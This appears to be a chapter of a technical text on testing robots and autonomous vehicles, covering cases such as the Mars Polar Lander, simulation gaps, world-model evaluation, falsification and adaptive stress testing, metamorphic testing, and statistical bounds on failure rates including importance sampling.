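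The robot may encounter the same timing in use that made a test fail, so rerunning the test until it passes can hide a real fault. One remedy is a simulated clock that advances only when every program has finished its step. This makes a failure repeatable and much easier to investigate, but it tests only one of the many orders in which the programs could run.

Engineers can also vary the order of messages on purpose. Chur and colleagues describe HAROS, a tool that works out from the source code how a ROS robot's programs communicate. It then sends these programs messages with different timing, order and content. The engineer has to supply correct rules, such as a speed limit, and the tool looks for a sequence of messages that breaks one.

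### Mars Polar Lander

A brief sensor signal probably caused the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999. The lander sent no data during its descent, so the cause is not certain, but JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) expresses little doubt that the software shut down the engines too early.

Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor that signalled contact with the ground. When the legs unfolded, about 1,500 m up, the movement could trigger these sensors for a few milliseconds. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and recorded a touchdown if two readings in a row were positive. It was meant to use this information only once the lander was 40 m above the ground, about a minute later.

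At 40 m, the software checked whether any sensor was stuck "on". The sensors passed this check because the false signals had ended long before. But the software had never cleared the touchdown it had recorded when the legs unfolded, so it would have switched off the engines at once. The lander would then have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second.

Whether the fault appeared depended on timing. With readings every 10 milliseconds, a false signal of at least 20 milliseconds always covers two readings, and one shorter than 10 milliseconds never does. A 12-millisecond signal covers two only if it starts in the 2 milliseconds before a reading, which happens one time in five. Ten tests with such a signal would all miss the fault about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). After the loss, engineers twice unfolded the legs of a similar lander in a vacuum chamber at Martian temperatures. The false signals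 lasted between 7.3 and 26.5 milliseconds, and in both tests at least one leg's signal would have shut down the engines.

The project had several chances to find the fault before launch. In June 1997, a test of the legs alone showed the false signals. Two weeks later, engineers reviewed the touchdown software without discussing those signals, and the engineer responsible for the sensors was not there. The requirements for the whole lander forbade the use of touchdown data above a set height, but the software requirements omitted that rule. Unit tests checked the software only against the software requirements, so they did not cover the rule.

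The testers ran the software with a sensor that was permanently on. The software correctly ignored it, which gave the team some confidence in the design. The testers did not run the software with a sensor that came on briefly and went off again.

In June 1998 the team unfolded the legs of the real lander with the flight software running. This test could have exposed the fault, but an error in a drawing had led technicians to wire the sensors wrongly, so the software received no signals from them. The technicians noticed the problem when they pushed up on the footpads and the software did not register a touchdown. They corrected the wiring and pushed again, and this time it did. But they never repeated the leg deployment, so they did not test how the software would respond to a false signal from an unfolding leg.

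Expert review didn't make up for the missing test. After NASA lost another Mars spacecraft in September 1999, a team of more than 50 senior specialists looked for ways the landing could fail. They listed a premature touchdown signal, but the contractor's description of the software and its tests satisfied them. A test of the similar lander that NASA was preparing for 2001 revealed the fault by accident. An engineer pressed too early on the button that simulates touchdown, let go, and was surprised when the engines later shut down. Adding one line of code to clear the old record before each new check fixed the problem.

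JPL recommends that engineers follow the rule "test as you fly, and fly as you test" and inject faults into the complete software. Fault injection matters at least as much here, because a realistic leg deployment test with correct wiring could still have missed the fault if the signals happened to be short. Injecting a 30-millisecond signal would have exposed it every time.

The way a test is set up can also hide a fault. The lander was supposed to switch to a backup radio receiver if it received nothing from Earth for a set time. But after landing, the software started this countdown only when a new command arrived, so if the main receiver had failed during the descent, the lander would never have switched. The tests missed this because the testers sent commands after each simulated landing to prepare the test, which started the countdown. The investigators found this second fault only after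 the loss.

### Ingenuity's sixth flight

The Mars helicopter Ingenuity completed five flights and nearly all of the 150 m first leg of its sixth before one lost image exposed the timestamp fault described earlier. Successful flights are therefore weak evidence against faults that only a rare event triggers. An integration test can create the event by removing one image on its way to the navigation software, and then check that every later image still has its own timestamp.

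The error in each timestamp may have been small. At 30 pictures a second, a picture labelled with its neighbour's timestamp would have been off by about 33 milliseconds. At the planned speed of 4 metres per second, the helicopter travels 13 cm in that time. An engineer who tested only the navigation software might have accepted a position error of that size.

The danger came from the control loop, in which the controller responded to the estimated motion 500 times a second. Replaying pictures from an earlier flight with one image missing could have shown that the estimates went wrong, but not how far the helicopter would tilt or whether it would stay in the air. To find that out, testers need to simulate a flight with the real navigation and control software.

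Such a test should also record what happens on the way to the landing site. NASA reports large control inputs and spikes in power consumption, which in a simulated flight would have revealed a serious problem even if the helicopter had landed safely. No earlier flight had needed the controller's full margin against timing errors. Injecting increasingly large timing errors in tests can measure that margin before a real flight has to rely on it.

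### Testing in the field

Manual field testing is common in robotics. In *Simulation for Robotics Test Automation*, Afzal, Katz and colleagues describe simulation as a potentially cheaper, safer and more reliable alternative, but it has not yet replaced field testing. *Thirty-One Challenges in Testing Automated Vehicles* draws on interviews with 13 experts from industry and research. Most of the challenges they raised were already known from the literature, but practitioners still considered many of those concerning simulation unsolved.

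Caldas, Piñera García and colleagues (2024), in *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems*, use *field-based testing* to mean both tests in the field and laboratory tests that use data from the field. In the field, engineers can test either a separate copy of the system or the one in service. Using a copy interferes less with the robot's work. But if the copy only receives the working robot's sensor data, it has the same weakness as a replay, because its commands don't move anything. Testing the robot in service avoids this problem, but an injected sensor error could then hurt someone.

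In *Testing Service Robots in the Field*, Ortega, Hochgeschwender and Berger followed the testing of a disinfection robot over ten months in 2020 and 2021. The robot drives through rooms and disinfects them with ultraviolet lamps. The lamps can harm people, so the robot must turn them off when its cameras detect someone nearby. The researchers interviewed three of the robot's developers and examined their test records.

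The developers first tested person detection with the robot standing still, then with furniture partly hiding the person, and then with the robot moving. Other tests covered navigation, and the final tests combined everything in a full disinfection run. Adding complications gradually makes a failure easier to trace. For example, if detection works when the robot is still but not when it turns, motion blur or a timing error is a likely cause.

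To choose distances for the detection tests, the developers made a table of sensor arrangements and distances. They marked where they expected a sensor to detect a person, where they expected it to fail and where they were unsure. They chose most of the tests from the uncertain cells and their borders, where they would learn the most from a result. However, all the written detection tests used one person, in one room, in natural light, so they provide little evidence about groups of people or rooms lit only by lamps.

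Two or three times a week, the developers also tested without a formal plan, trying new situations that might make the robot misbehave. They found cases this way that their risk assessment could have missed, and added some to the planned tests. They ran more variations than they had written down.

The developers had built a tool to link requirements, software faults and test runs, but used it only occasionally because filling it in took too long for such a small team. The campaign produced 1,656 files of recorded messages. After merging files that belonged together, Ortega and colleagues had to leave out 238 because nothing linked them to a particular test. The developers had also saved only the messages relevant to each test, so even a well-labelled recording may lack the data needed to investigate a different component later.

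## Simulated sensors and how well simulation predicts reality

Engineers run many closed-loop tests in simulators, where a robot can hit an obstacle thousands of times without damage. Whether the results apply to the real robot depends largely on how the simulator produces its sensor readings. The difference between how a robot behaves in simulation and in reality is called the *simulation gap*.

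### Rendering and added noise

A conventional simulator stores the shape and position of every object and computes motion from the laws of physics. It produces a camera image by rendering the scene from the camera's position, as a video game does. For a lidar, it traces each laser pulse to the first surface it hits and returns the distance. For an inertial unit, it takes acceleration and rotation from the simulated motion. These readings are free of sensor error, so the engineer adds noise, bias and dropouts.

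Simulated sensor data lacks any error that nobody thought to add. A real lidar may get no usable return from a glass door, but a simple simulated one measures the distance to the door as accurately as it would to a wall. A simulated inertial unit never saturates unless someone gives it a maximum rate. Chur and colleagues list sensor noise, friction and material deformation among the things that are hard to reproduce in robot simulators. The simulated scene can also be incomplete. For example, the Hakuto-R Moon lander crashed in 2023 after flying over terrain that its simulations had not included.

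Simulating how a sensor works can give more realistic errors than adding noise to a perfect reading. A stereo camera estimates depth by matching points between two images, and it makes mistakes where the matching fails. *Real-time on-board obstacle avoidance for UAVs based on embedded stereo vision* (2018) describes testing a drone in the AirSim simulator, whose depth maps didn't resemble those the drone's own stereo matching would produce. The simulator in *Some Modifications to Our End-to-End UAV Planner* (2026) instead renders a speckle pattern onto the scene and computes depth by stereo matching, as the real camera does. Its errors should therefore tend to appear where the real camera's do.

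Some simulators leave out the sensors and give the planner the true position of every obstacle. They run faster, but they can't reveal a perception error.

### Reconstructed scenes and world models

Engineers can also reconstruct a scene from a recorded drive. One method, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as many small, soft-edged coloured blobs. Software adjusts the blobs until the rendered images match the recorded ones, and can then render the scene from nearby positions. The result keeps the clutter and lighting of the real street, but it has no information about surfaces that the cameras never saw. Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company, reports that the images break down when the simulated route differs too much from the recorded one. Waymo was promoting an alternative, but this limit follows from how splatting works. The limit matters for testing sensor errors because an error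 that makes the car swerve also takes it off the recorded route.

Waymo's alternative is a *world model*, a neural network that predicts the next sensor frames from the previous ones and the robot's actions. The driving software or policy chooses an action based on the generated frames, and the model uses that action to generate the next ones. Waymo's model generates both camera images and lidar data, and is built on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind. Engineers can change the route, the weather or the other traffic, and can request events that the company's cars have never recorded, such as encountering an elephant. Waymo's announcement includes many examples but no comparison of the generated readings, or the car's reactions to them, with real drives.

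World models make errors that conventional simulators don't, such as generating a realistic frame that could not have followed from the robot's action. For instance, an object may appear from nowhere, or a gripper that missed a cup may be holding it in the next frame. World models can learn to reproduce ordinary blur and glare from their training videos. But those videos probably contain few examples of frozen cameras or wrong timestamps, so engineers would still need to inject such faults themselves.

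### Measuring the simulation gap

The most direct way to measure how well simulation predicts reality is to use *paired runs*. The engineer runs the same software from the same starting conditions in simulation and on the real robot, then compares the results.

When researchers have several versions of a policy, they often compute the Pearson correlation between the simulated and real success rates. It is 1 if plotting one rate against the other gives points on a rising straight line, and 0 if there is no linear relationship. The *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV) measures how badly the simulator misranks the policies. For each policy, it takes the largest difference in real success rate between that policy and any other that the simulator puts in the wrong order relative to it. The MMRV is the average of these differences over all the policies. Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 70%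 and 40% of real runs, and the simulator swaps the first two. The MMRV is (0.10 + 0.10 + 0) / 3, or about 0.07.

These measures help an engineer choose between two versions, but a simulator can score perfectly on both measures and still miss many failures. Suppose five versions of the cart's software fail in 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 of 100 real approaches, and in 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30 of 100 simulated ones. The correlation is 1 and the MMRV is 0, yet the simulator shows only six failures for every ten real ones.

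A simulator can match the real success rate and still miss every real failure. If 10 of 100 tests fail in simulation and a different 10 fail in reality, both success rates are 90%, and simulation and reality agree on 80 of the 100 tests. An engineer who uses simulation to look for failures should therefore measure what share of the real failures also occur in simulation (the *recall*) and what share of the simulated failures are real (the *precision*).

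A fourth kind of measurement tests perception separately, by giving the software real and simulated sensor data and comparing the results. *Some Modifications to Our End-to-End UAV Planner* describes a variant. The team trained a drone's planning network on perfect simulated depth, ran it on recorded data from a real depth camera, and checked its planned paths for collisions against both the camera's depth image and a more accurate point cloud of the surroundings. The network is at fault if a path hits an obstacle visible in the depth image, but the camera is the more likely cause if the obstacle appears only in the point cloud. The network coped fairly well with differences in image style and noise, and the main problem was depth error that grew with distance. For this drone, simulating that error would probably help more than making the images look more realistic.

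### The same tests in different simulators

Repeating simulated tests on real vehicles is expensive and sometimes dangerous, so researchers often compare simulators with each other. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) reports tests of a pedestrian-detection system in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. Of 236 scenarios in which the car and the pedestrian came dangerously close in Pro-SiVIC, 24 were safe in PreScan. Verdicts also often changed when the researchers moved tests from PreScan to Pro-SiVIC. The simulators modelled motion differently, and their built-in sensors may have differed too.

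*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) tested two driving systems, Autoware Mini and FrenetiX, by running 592 driving scenarios in both a simple and a detailed simulator. For Autoware Mini, the detailed simulator generated lidar readings, while the simple one supplied the true positions of obstacles. The two simulators agreed on 78.5% of the scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX.

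However, nearly all of this agreement was on passes, and only 1.7% of all scenarios failed in both simulators. The simple simulator reproduced about 11% of the detailed simulator's failures for one driving system and 25% for the other. Fewer than one in ten of the failures it reported also occurred in the detailed simulator. A program that answered "pass" every time would therefore have agreed with the detailed simulator more often than the simple simulator did. (The paper describes missed failures as the more common type of disagreement, but its precision and recall figures imply that spurious failures were. Both were common.)

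The simple simulator's speed did not make up for this. In a scenario where another car cuts in, it ran about 610 tests per session, but the detailed simulator confirmed none of the failures those tests found. The detailed simulator ran 320 tests in the same time and found about 129 failures.

Sorokin and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict in which scenarios the two simulators would agree, and used the simple one only for those. On average, this method found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as the detailed simulator alone. But when they used the detailed simulator to rerun a sample of tests that had passed in the simple one, 20% failed in one emergency-braking scenario and 16% failed for FrenetiX. The detailed simulator is also only a model, so these results don't establish how a real car would behave.

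Other researchers use several simulators to decide which results to trust. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) treats a test result as more reliable when the simulators agree. In *Two is Better Than One* (2023), combining two simulators gave better predictions of how a lane-keeping model would behave on a *digital twin*, a simulation built to match a particular physical vehicle.

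Agreement between two simulators is weak evidence if both leave out the same thing, such as rain on the lidar. It is also risky to discard a failure because only one simulator shows it, since that simulator may be the only one that models the cause.

### Repeated runs that disagree

The same test can also produce different results when repeated in the same simulator. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found inconsistent results in 1% to 5% of simulated driving tests, with the percentage depending on how the researchers defined a failure. They excluded these tests from their data, which makes sense when training a classifier. But an engineer should usually keep them, because a test that sometimes fails may be close to the limit of what the car can handle.

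Fixing a simulator's random seed may not remove timing differences between programs, and a learned policy can add further variation. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) includes among its test systems GR00T N1.7, a policy for robot arms that may choose different actions from the same starting scene and instruction, so two runs can end very differently.

One simulated run and one real run are not enough to measure the gap between simulation and reality. If a test passes in 60% of simulated runs, a single real failure does not indicate a discrepancy. Engineers need to repeat both kinds of run and compare the failure rates.

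### Drone failures replayed in flight

In *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026) used simulation to look for failures, then tried to reproduce them on a real drone. In their search-and-rescue system, control passes between a mission program, the PX4 autopilot and a human pilot. They ran 11,160 simulated tests, varying the timing of commands and, in some tests, the wind, GPS quality and compass interference. The team grouped the 77 failed runs into 11 cases, three of which turned out to be mistakes in the test oracle.

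The team replayed six of the remaining eight cases on a six-rotor drone running the same software, and four reproduced. In one, the drone ignored the pilot's attempt to take control during takeoff. In another, it kept switching between flying and landing, and the pilot had to intervene to prevent a crash. The developers had found only one of the failures in 18 months of ordinary simulation and flight tests.

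The two cases that did not reproduce both involved the *geofence*, a virtual boundary that the drone should not cross. In simulation, the drone delayed or ignored the pilot's command after crossing the geofence, but in the field the drone obeyed. The real geofence also often triggered earlier than expected, so the simulated version was probably unrealistic.

Four out of six is encouraging, but most of these failures came from how the software handled commands, and the simulator ran the same software as the drone, so the experiment provides much less evidence about simulated sensors. The team did not fly two of the cases, including one in which GPS noise made the drone switch erratically between modes, which they left out because they couldn't easily control GPS conditions outdoors. Replaying simulated failures also can't reveal failures that the simulator missed. To find those, engineers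 have to start with real failures and check whether the simulator reproduces them.

### World models checked on real robots

The largest of these checks on robot arms compares all runs, not only those that failed in simulation, so it covers both failures that the simulation wrongly predicts and real failures that it misses. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) adapted Google's video generator Veo 2 to predict the views from a two-armed robot's four cameras. They tested eight versions of a policy on five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and compared the predictions with more than 1,600 real trials.

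The world model ranked the versions accurately, but its predicted success rates were too low. It also predicted which changes to a scene would lower success rates the most. For the best version, the correlation between predicted and real success rates across four kinds of change was 0.86, and the MMRV was 0.06. The team then edited hazards into the images to look for unsafe behaviour. When told to grab a block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand, and the real robot did the same in a test with props. But each run lasted only eight seconds, people had to score the videos, and the model handled contact with small objects poorly.

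Some later studies report higher correlations. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six policies, each tested in 90 matched sessions. But the world model received the first image and the policy's complete sequence of actions, so the policy never had to react to a generated image. Predicting how a known series of movements ends is easier than predicting what a policy will do in a closed loop. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 for policies that did react to generated images.

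Choromanski and colleagues' model predicted success rates that were too low, while both world models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) predicted rates that were too high, so engineers can't apply one standard correction to every model. The second comparison is also uncertain because it used only five real runs for each policy and task. If a policy's true success rate is 50%, the standard error of its measured rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 5), or about 22 percentage points.

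World models can overestimate success rates, partly because they can show failed grasps as successful. In *DreamTrue* (2026), this happened most clearly with policies that rarely succeeded. Additional training reduced the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, but the researchers compared the predictions with results from a conventional simulator, not real robots.

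Saving computing time can also change how robot policies rank in simulation. Many world models refine each prediction in several steps, and using fewer steps is faster. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), the policy Octo ranked above OpenVLA in some models that used only two steps, although OpenVLA does better on the real robot.

Realistic images are not a reliable sign of a good world model. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with real robot runs and found that short-term visual quality mattered less than whether the model kept following the robot's actions over a long run.

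*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven world models also predict how policies fail. The main comparison used RoboTwin, a conventional simulator of two-armed robots. The study sorted failures into planning errors, such as reaching for the wrong object, and execution errors, such as dropping the right one. The models' predictions of how often each type occurred were off by 16 to 34 percentage points on average. All seven, including the one that best predicted overall success rates, were poor at predicting how policies differ in the stage at which they fail.

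Zhang and colleagues also chose pairs of similar scenes where a policy's success rate dropped sharply from one to the other, for example because an object had moved. The world models underestimated the drop in 95.2% of the comparisons. An engineer who used such a model to decide how far a basket can move before the policy fails would probably allow too much movement.

### Why engineers use simulation anyway

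In *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems*, Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues (2025) studied simulation at ANYbotics, which makes the four-legged inspection robot ANYmal. They used Surrealist, a tool originally built for drones, to create difficult tests by moving and resizing simulated obstacles.

Surrealist used five basic scenes to produce 429 tests designed to defeat an experimental navigation algorithm. The algorithm succeeded in 40.3% of them, and the safety layer stopped the robot in another 42.2%. A second algorithm succeeded in 71.2% of the same tests, with 7.7% safety stops. This comparison is biased towards the second algorithm because the tests targeted the weaknesses of the first. But the second algorithm also succeeded in 68.3% of 422 tests designed to defeat it, so much of the improvement is probably real. Because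 the tests were deliberately hard, none of these percentages predict how often the robot would succeed at a customer's site.

ANYbotics then used the tool for six months on its own algorithms. Those results are confidential, so the evidence comes mainly from a survey of eight engineers, only three of whom had used the tool. Half said they had no concerns about the simulation gap, and the rest had only marginal ones. They worried most about the lack of perception noise and moving objects, and about overly simple shapes, since obstacles at industrial sites are rarely neat boxes and cylinders.

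Some engineers trusted the simulator because the failures it showed matched those they later saw on real robots. Surrealist had already shown every failure that one engineer had seen. But field tests of the company's current release revealed two new types of failure, and the team asked for simulated tests to reproduce them.

Converting a real failure into a simulated test can take a lot of work, and three of the eight engineers rated the effort as high. *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (MazraehKhatiri, 2026) describes how Surrealist automates this for drones by starting with the log of a real flight and adjusting the simulated obstacles until the simulated flight matches the real one. ANYbotics did not yet have this feature during the study.

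Simulation can save a lot of work. Ma and colleagues cite an evaluation of the policy OpenVLA in which 2,500 real runs took 100 hours of human work. Simulation also lets engineers test two versions of the software in the same scenes. All eight engineers at ANYbotics considered the tool useful for checking that a new version had not broken something that worked before. This check doesn't require the simulated success rate to match the real one.

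One engineer would not release a navigation algorithm without testing it in Surrealist. Another wanted further real-world tests to cover unexpected interactions and the limits of the robot's onboard computer. Khatiri and colleagues recommend simulation for searching widely for navigation flaws, and physical tests for conditions where perception may get worse. Most sensor errors need physical tests, unless engineers have checked the simulated sensor against recordings from the real one.

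## Finding rare failures and estimating how often they occur

With a usable simulator, an engineer can run the warehouse cart through thousands of approaches overnight. Nobody can watch them all, so a program has to judge each run using the test oracle. A precise oracle can also guide the search for runs that fail.

### Requirements a program can check

Some requirements must hold throughout a run, while others only have to come true once. *Temporal logic*, a notation for statements about sequences of events, has an operator for each. "Always" means that a condition holds at every moment from now on, as in "always, the cart is not touching the pallet". "Eventually" means that it holds at some moment, now or later, as in "eventually, the cart reaches the loading bay". A third operator, "until", means that one condition holds up to the moment when a second becomes true, and that the second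 does become true at some point. For example, the cart's integration test required the cart to stay still until localisation had reported a valid position.

Engineers can combine these operators. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office robot that must keep returning to two offices, never enter the conference room while it is in use, and visit the break room at least once. The paper also describes *signal temporal logic*, which applies to measured quantities and adds time limits, such as "within 10 seconds". Araujo and colleagues found that robot-testing researchers state requirements in temporal logic more often than in any other notation, though few of the papers they reviewed offer evidence from industry. A robot can also check such formulas while it works, a use covered later.

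In signal temporal logic, each run gets a pass or fail result and a *robustness score* that shows how close it came to failing. The score is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it doesn't. Suppose a robot's clearance from obstacles must always exceed 0.3 m. The score at each moment is the clearance minus 0.3 m, and the score for "always" is the lowest of these in the run. If the smallest clearance was 0.45 m, the run's score is 0.15 m. For "eventually", the score is the highest instead, because the requirement only has to hold at one moment.

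When two requirements must both hold, the combined score is the lower of their two scores. Scores in different units, such as metres and metres per second, can't be meaningfully compared, so the engineer should first divide each by a margin that matters for that quantity. The combined score also reflects only the worst moment, so a run with one close pass can score the same as a run with fifty.

### Searching for a run that fails

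*Falsification* is a search for disturbances that make the robustness score negative. A program picks a disturbance, simulates a run, computes the score, and uses the result to choose the next disturbance. For the cart, the disturbance might be a constant bias in the range finder. If we ignore the gap between readings, a bias of 0.1 m leaves the cart 0.3 m from the pallet when it stops, and a bias of 0.2 m leaves it 0.2 m away. A pass/fail oracle would pass both runs, which gives the program no basis for choosing the next bias. The robustness score falls as the bias grows, so the program tries larger biases and in a few more steps reaches 0.4 m, where the cart touches the pallet.

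The search works less well when the score doesn't change as a test gets closer to failure, as with the touchdown fault in Mars Polar Lander. False signals lasting 5 and 9 milliseconds would both have led to a normal landing, so landing speed would not have guided the search toward longer signals. The engineer would have needed a score based on the software's internal state, such as the number of consecutive positive readings it had received.

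Falsification can handle much larger systems than mathematical proof, but a search that finds no failures generally doesn't show that none exist. The search can also find failures that hardly matter. Almost any robot fails if its range finder is wrong by 5 m. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the robot's lane at the last moment. No driving software could avoid that crash, so finding it doesn't help the developers.

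### The most probable failure

*Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. If *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are the disturbances at each step, such as the errors in successive readings, and *p* is their probability density, the search tries to

maximise *p*(*x*₁) × *p*(*x*₂) × … × *p*(*x*ₜ), provided that the run ends in failure.

In the earlier example with independent noise, the cart brakes too late if its readings at true distances of 1.8, 1.6 and 1.4 m all exceed 1.8 m. This is most likely to happen with errors just above 0, 0.2 and 0.4 m. An error of 0.4 m in all three readings would also make the cart brake too late, but it is about a million times less probable under this noise model. If the real sensor tends to have a bias, the search therefore misleads the engineer by ranking the most likely real cause near the bottom, because the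 model treats the three equal errors as independent.

Lee and colleagues run the search with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize its total reward. The reward for each disturbance is the logarithm of its probability density. Adding these logarithms corresponds to multiplying the densities, so more probable runs have higher totals. A run that ends in failure also gets a bonus, while a run that ends safely gets a penalty equal to its distance from failure. The bonus has to be large, or the search would favor probable runs in which nothing goes wrong.

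The team used this method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that detects approaching aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend. They defined a failure as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied ACAS X as a compiled program, and the team could not read or reset its internal state. The search therefore chose a random seed for each step and returned to an earlier moment by replaying the same seeds from the start. This works only if the same seeds always produce the same run, which isn't true of every robot simulator.

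The search found failures in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 between three. Plain random sampling found none in two-aircraft encounters when given the same computing time. In some of the three-aircraft failures, ACAS X told all three pilots to climb at the same rate, so they got no further apart vertically. This can happen because the system coordinates aircraft in pairs. The developers already knew about the problem and were working on it.

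Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side and searched for encounters in which only one of them failed. Of 2,700 starting situations, 10 led to failures only with ACAS X and 22 only with TCAS. Developers could use the same method to compare a robot's new software with the previous release.

All these searches varied how the pilots flew and assumed noiseless sensors, so they provide no evidence about how ACAS X handles sensor errors. Their results also depended on the pilot model. In some failures, a pilot suddenly climbed or dived towards the other aircraft. Lee and colleagues consider this even rarer than their model implied, because the real system alerts pilots to nearby traffic beforehand and the simulator omitted those alerts.

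### Comparing related runs

Sometimes nobody knows what the right behaviour is. A crowded warehouse, for example, has no single correct path. With *metamorphic testing*, an engineer can still test the robot by running it twice, with a change between runs whose effect they can predict. If the engineer rotates the whole warehouse by 30 degrees, including the cart, the cart should follow the same path, also rotated. If the pallet is 1 m further away, the cart should brake 1 m later.

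The test in which researchers removed the bottle of salad dressing from a robot arm's scene used the same idea. They didn't need to know how the arm should move without the bottle, only that the arm shouldn't still reach for it.

A metamorphic test can miss an error that affects both runs equally. A range finder with a bias of 0.5 m passes both of the cart's tests, because the cart brakes 0.5 m too late every time. Random noise can cause false alarms, because two runs of the same scene may differ without any fault. The engineer can measure that variation first and count only larger differences. The predicted effect also has to be right. For example, mirroring a street may not mirror the correct behavior of a self-driving car, because it puts all the traffic on the wrong side of the road.

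### What a series of clean runs establishes

The search steered towards failures, so the 18 it found in 100 encounters do not give a failure rate. When researchers drew nearly 6 million encounters at random from the same traffic model, a later version of ACAS X failed in about one in 5,700. Estimating a rate requires either drawing runs at random from the conditions the robot will meet or correcting for how the engineer chose the runs.

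Often a series of random runs contains no failures at all. If each run fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that *n* runs all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with *n* clean runs, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 300 clean runs, the engineer can claim with 95% confidence that the cart fails in at most 1% of runs. This means that if the true rate were above 1%, 300 clean runs in a row would occur less than 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below 1% need not be 95%, since it also depends on what was known about the cart beforehand. If one of the 300 runs fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, or 1.6%.

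*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND, applied this calculation to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring a fatality rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. A fleet that was 20% safer than human drivers would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

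Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone before putting the cars on sale. However, reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the minimum failure-free distance is only 3.9 million miles for injuries, compared with 275 million for deaths. The time needed also depends on the size of the fleet. Kalra (2016) noted in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in six weeks.

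### When the bound is wrong

The 3/*n* bound assumes independent runs. Suppose the 300 runs consist of 30 scenes with 10 runs each. If every run of a scene gives the same result, the engineer effectively has 30 trials, and the bound is 10% rather than 1%. If the results within a scene have a correlation of 0.5, a common approximation divides the number of runs by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5, or 5.5. The 300 runs then count as about 55, and the bound is about 5.5%. Running new scenes therefore usually adds more evidence than repeating old ones.

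The bound also holds only if the software stayed the same across all the runs. If the 300 runs cover three releases with 100 runs each, the bound for the current release is 3%, unless the engineer can show that the updates didn't affect braking. Fixing a fault and rerunning the same 300 tests gives even weaker evidence, because the developers have adapted the software to those tests. They need new runs, drawn at random from the same range of conditions.

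In simulation, the bound also depends on the noise model. With independent noise, the cart brakes too late about 4 times in 10 million, so a million simulated approaches would probably all pass, giving a bound of 3 in a million. But if the real range finder has one random offset per run, the true rate is about 3 in 100,000, ten times the bound. More simulated runs with independent noise would push the bound further below the true rate.

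### Sampling dangerous conditions more often

Plain random testing is slow because most runs are uneventful. *Importance sampling* draws dangerous conditions more often than they really occur, then corrects for this in the calculation. *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) sets out the procedure for cars:

1. Start from the natural distribution of conditions, *p*(*x*), and choose a harsher one, *q*(*x*).
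2. Draw test cases from *q*.
3. Run each test, and record 1 for a crash and 0 for a safe run.
4. Multiply each result by the weight *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), and average over all the runs.

In the earlier case of one random offset per run, with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, the cart brakes too late when the offset exceeds 0.4 m, or about 3.2 times in 100,000. Instead of drawing offsets around 0, the engineer draws them around 0.4 m with the same spread, so about half the runs fail. The weight for an offset of *x* metres is then exp(8 − 40*x*). Four runs might look like this:

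| Offset drawn | Result | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 m | pass | 0 |
| 0.38 m | pass | 0 |
| 0.42 m | fail | 0.000151 |
| 0.50 m | fail | 0.000006 |

The average is 0.000039, or about 4 in 100,000. Four runs would usually give a less accurate estimate, but after 1,000 runs the standard error would be about 7% of the true rate. Plain sampling would need about 7 million runs for the same precision.

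A poor choice of *q* can hide a failure. Suppose an offset below −0.3 m also causes a collision, because the cart brakes too early and the cart behind runs into it. This happens in about 135 of every 100,000 runs, but an engineer who draws offsets around 0.4 m will almost never draw one below −0.3 m. The estimate stays at about 3 in 100,000 with a small standard error, while the true rate is more than 40 times higher.

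The method is still unbiased. An offset of −0.3 m is extremely unlikely to be drawn, but it would have a weight of nearly 500 million. Such draws would correct the average over an enormous number of repetitions, which doesn't help an engineer with only 1,000 runs. A practical safeguard is to draw half the runs from the natural distribution. No weight can then exceed 2, and 10,000 runs should include about seven of the rear-end collisions.

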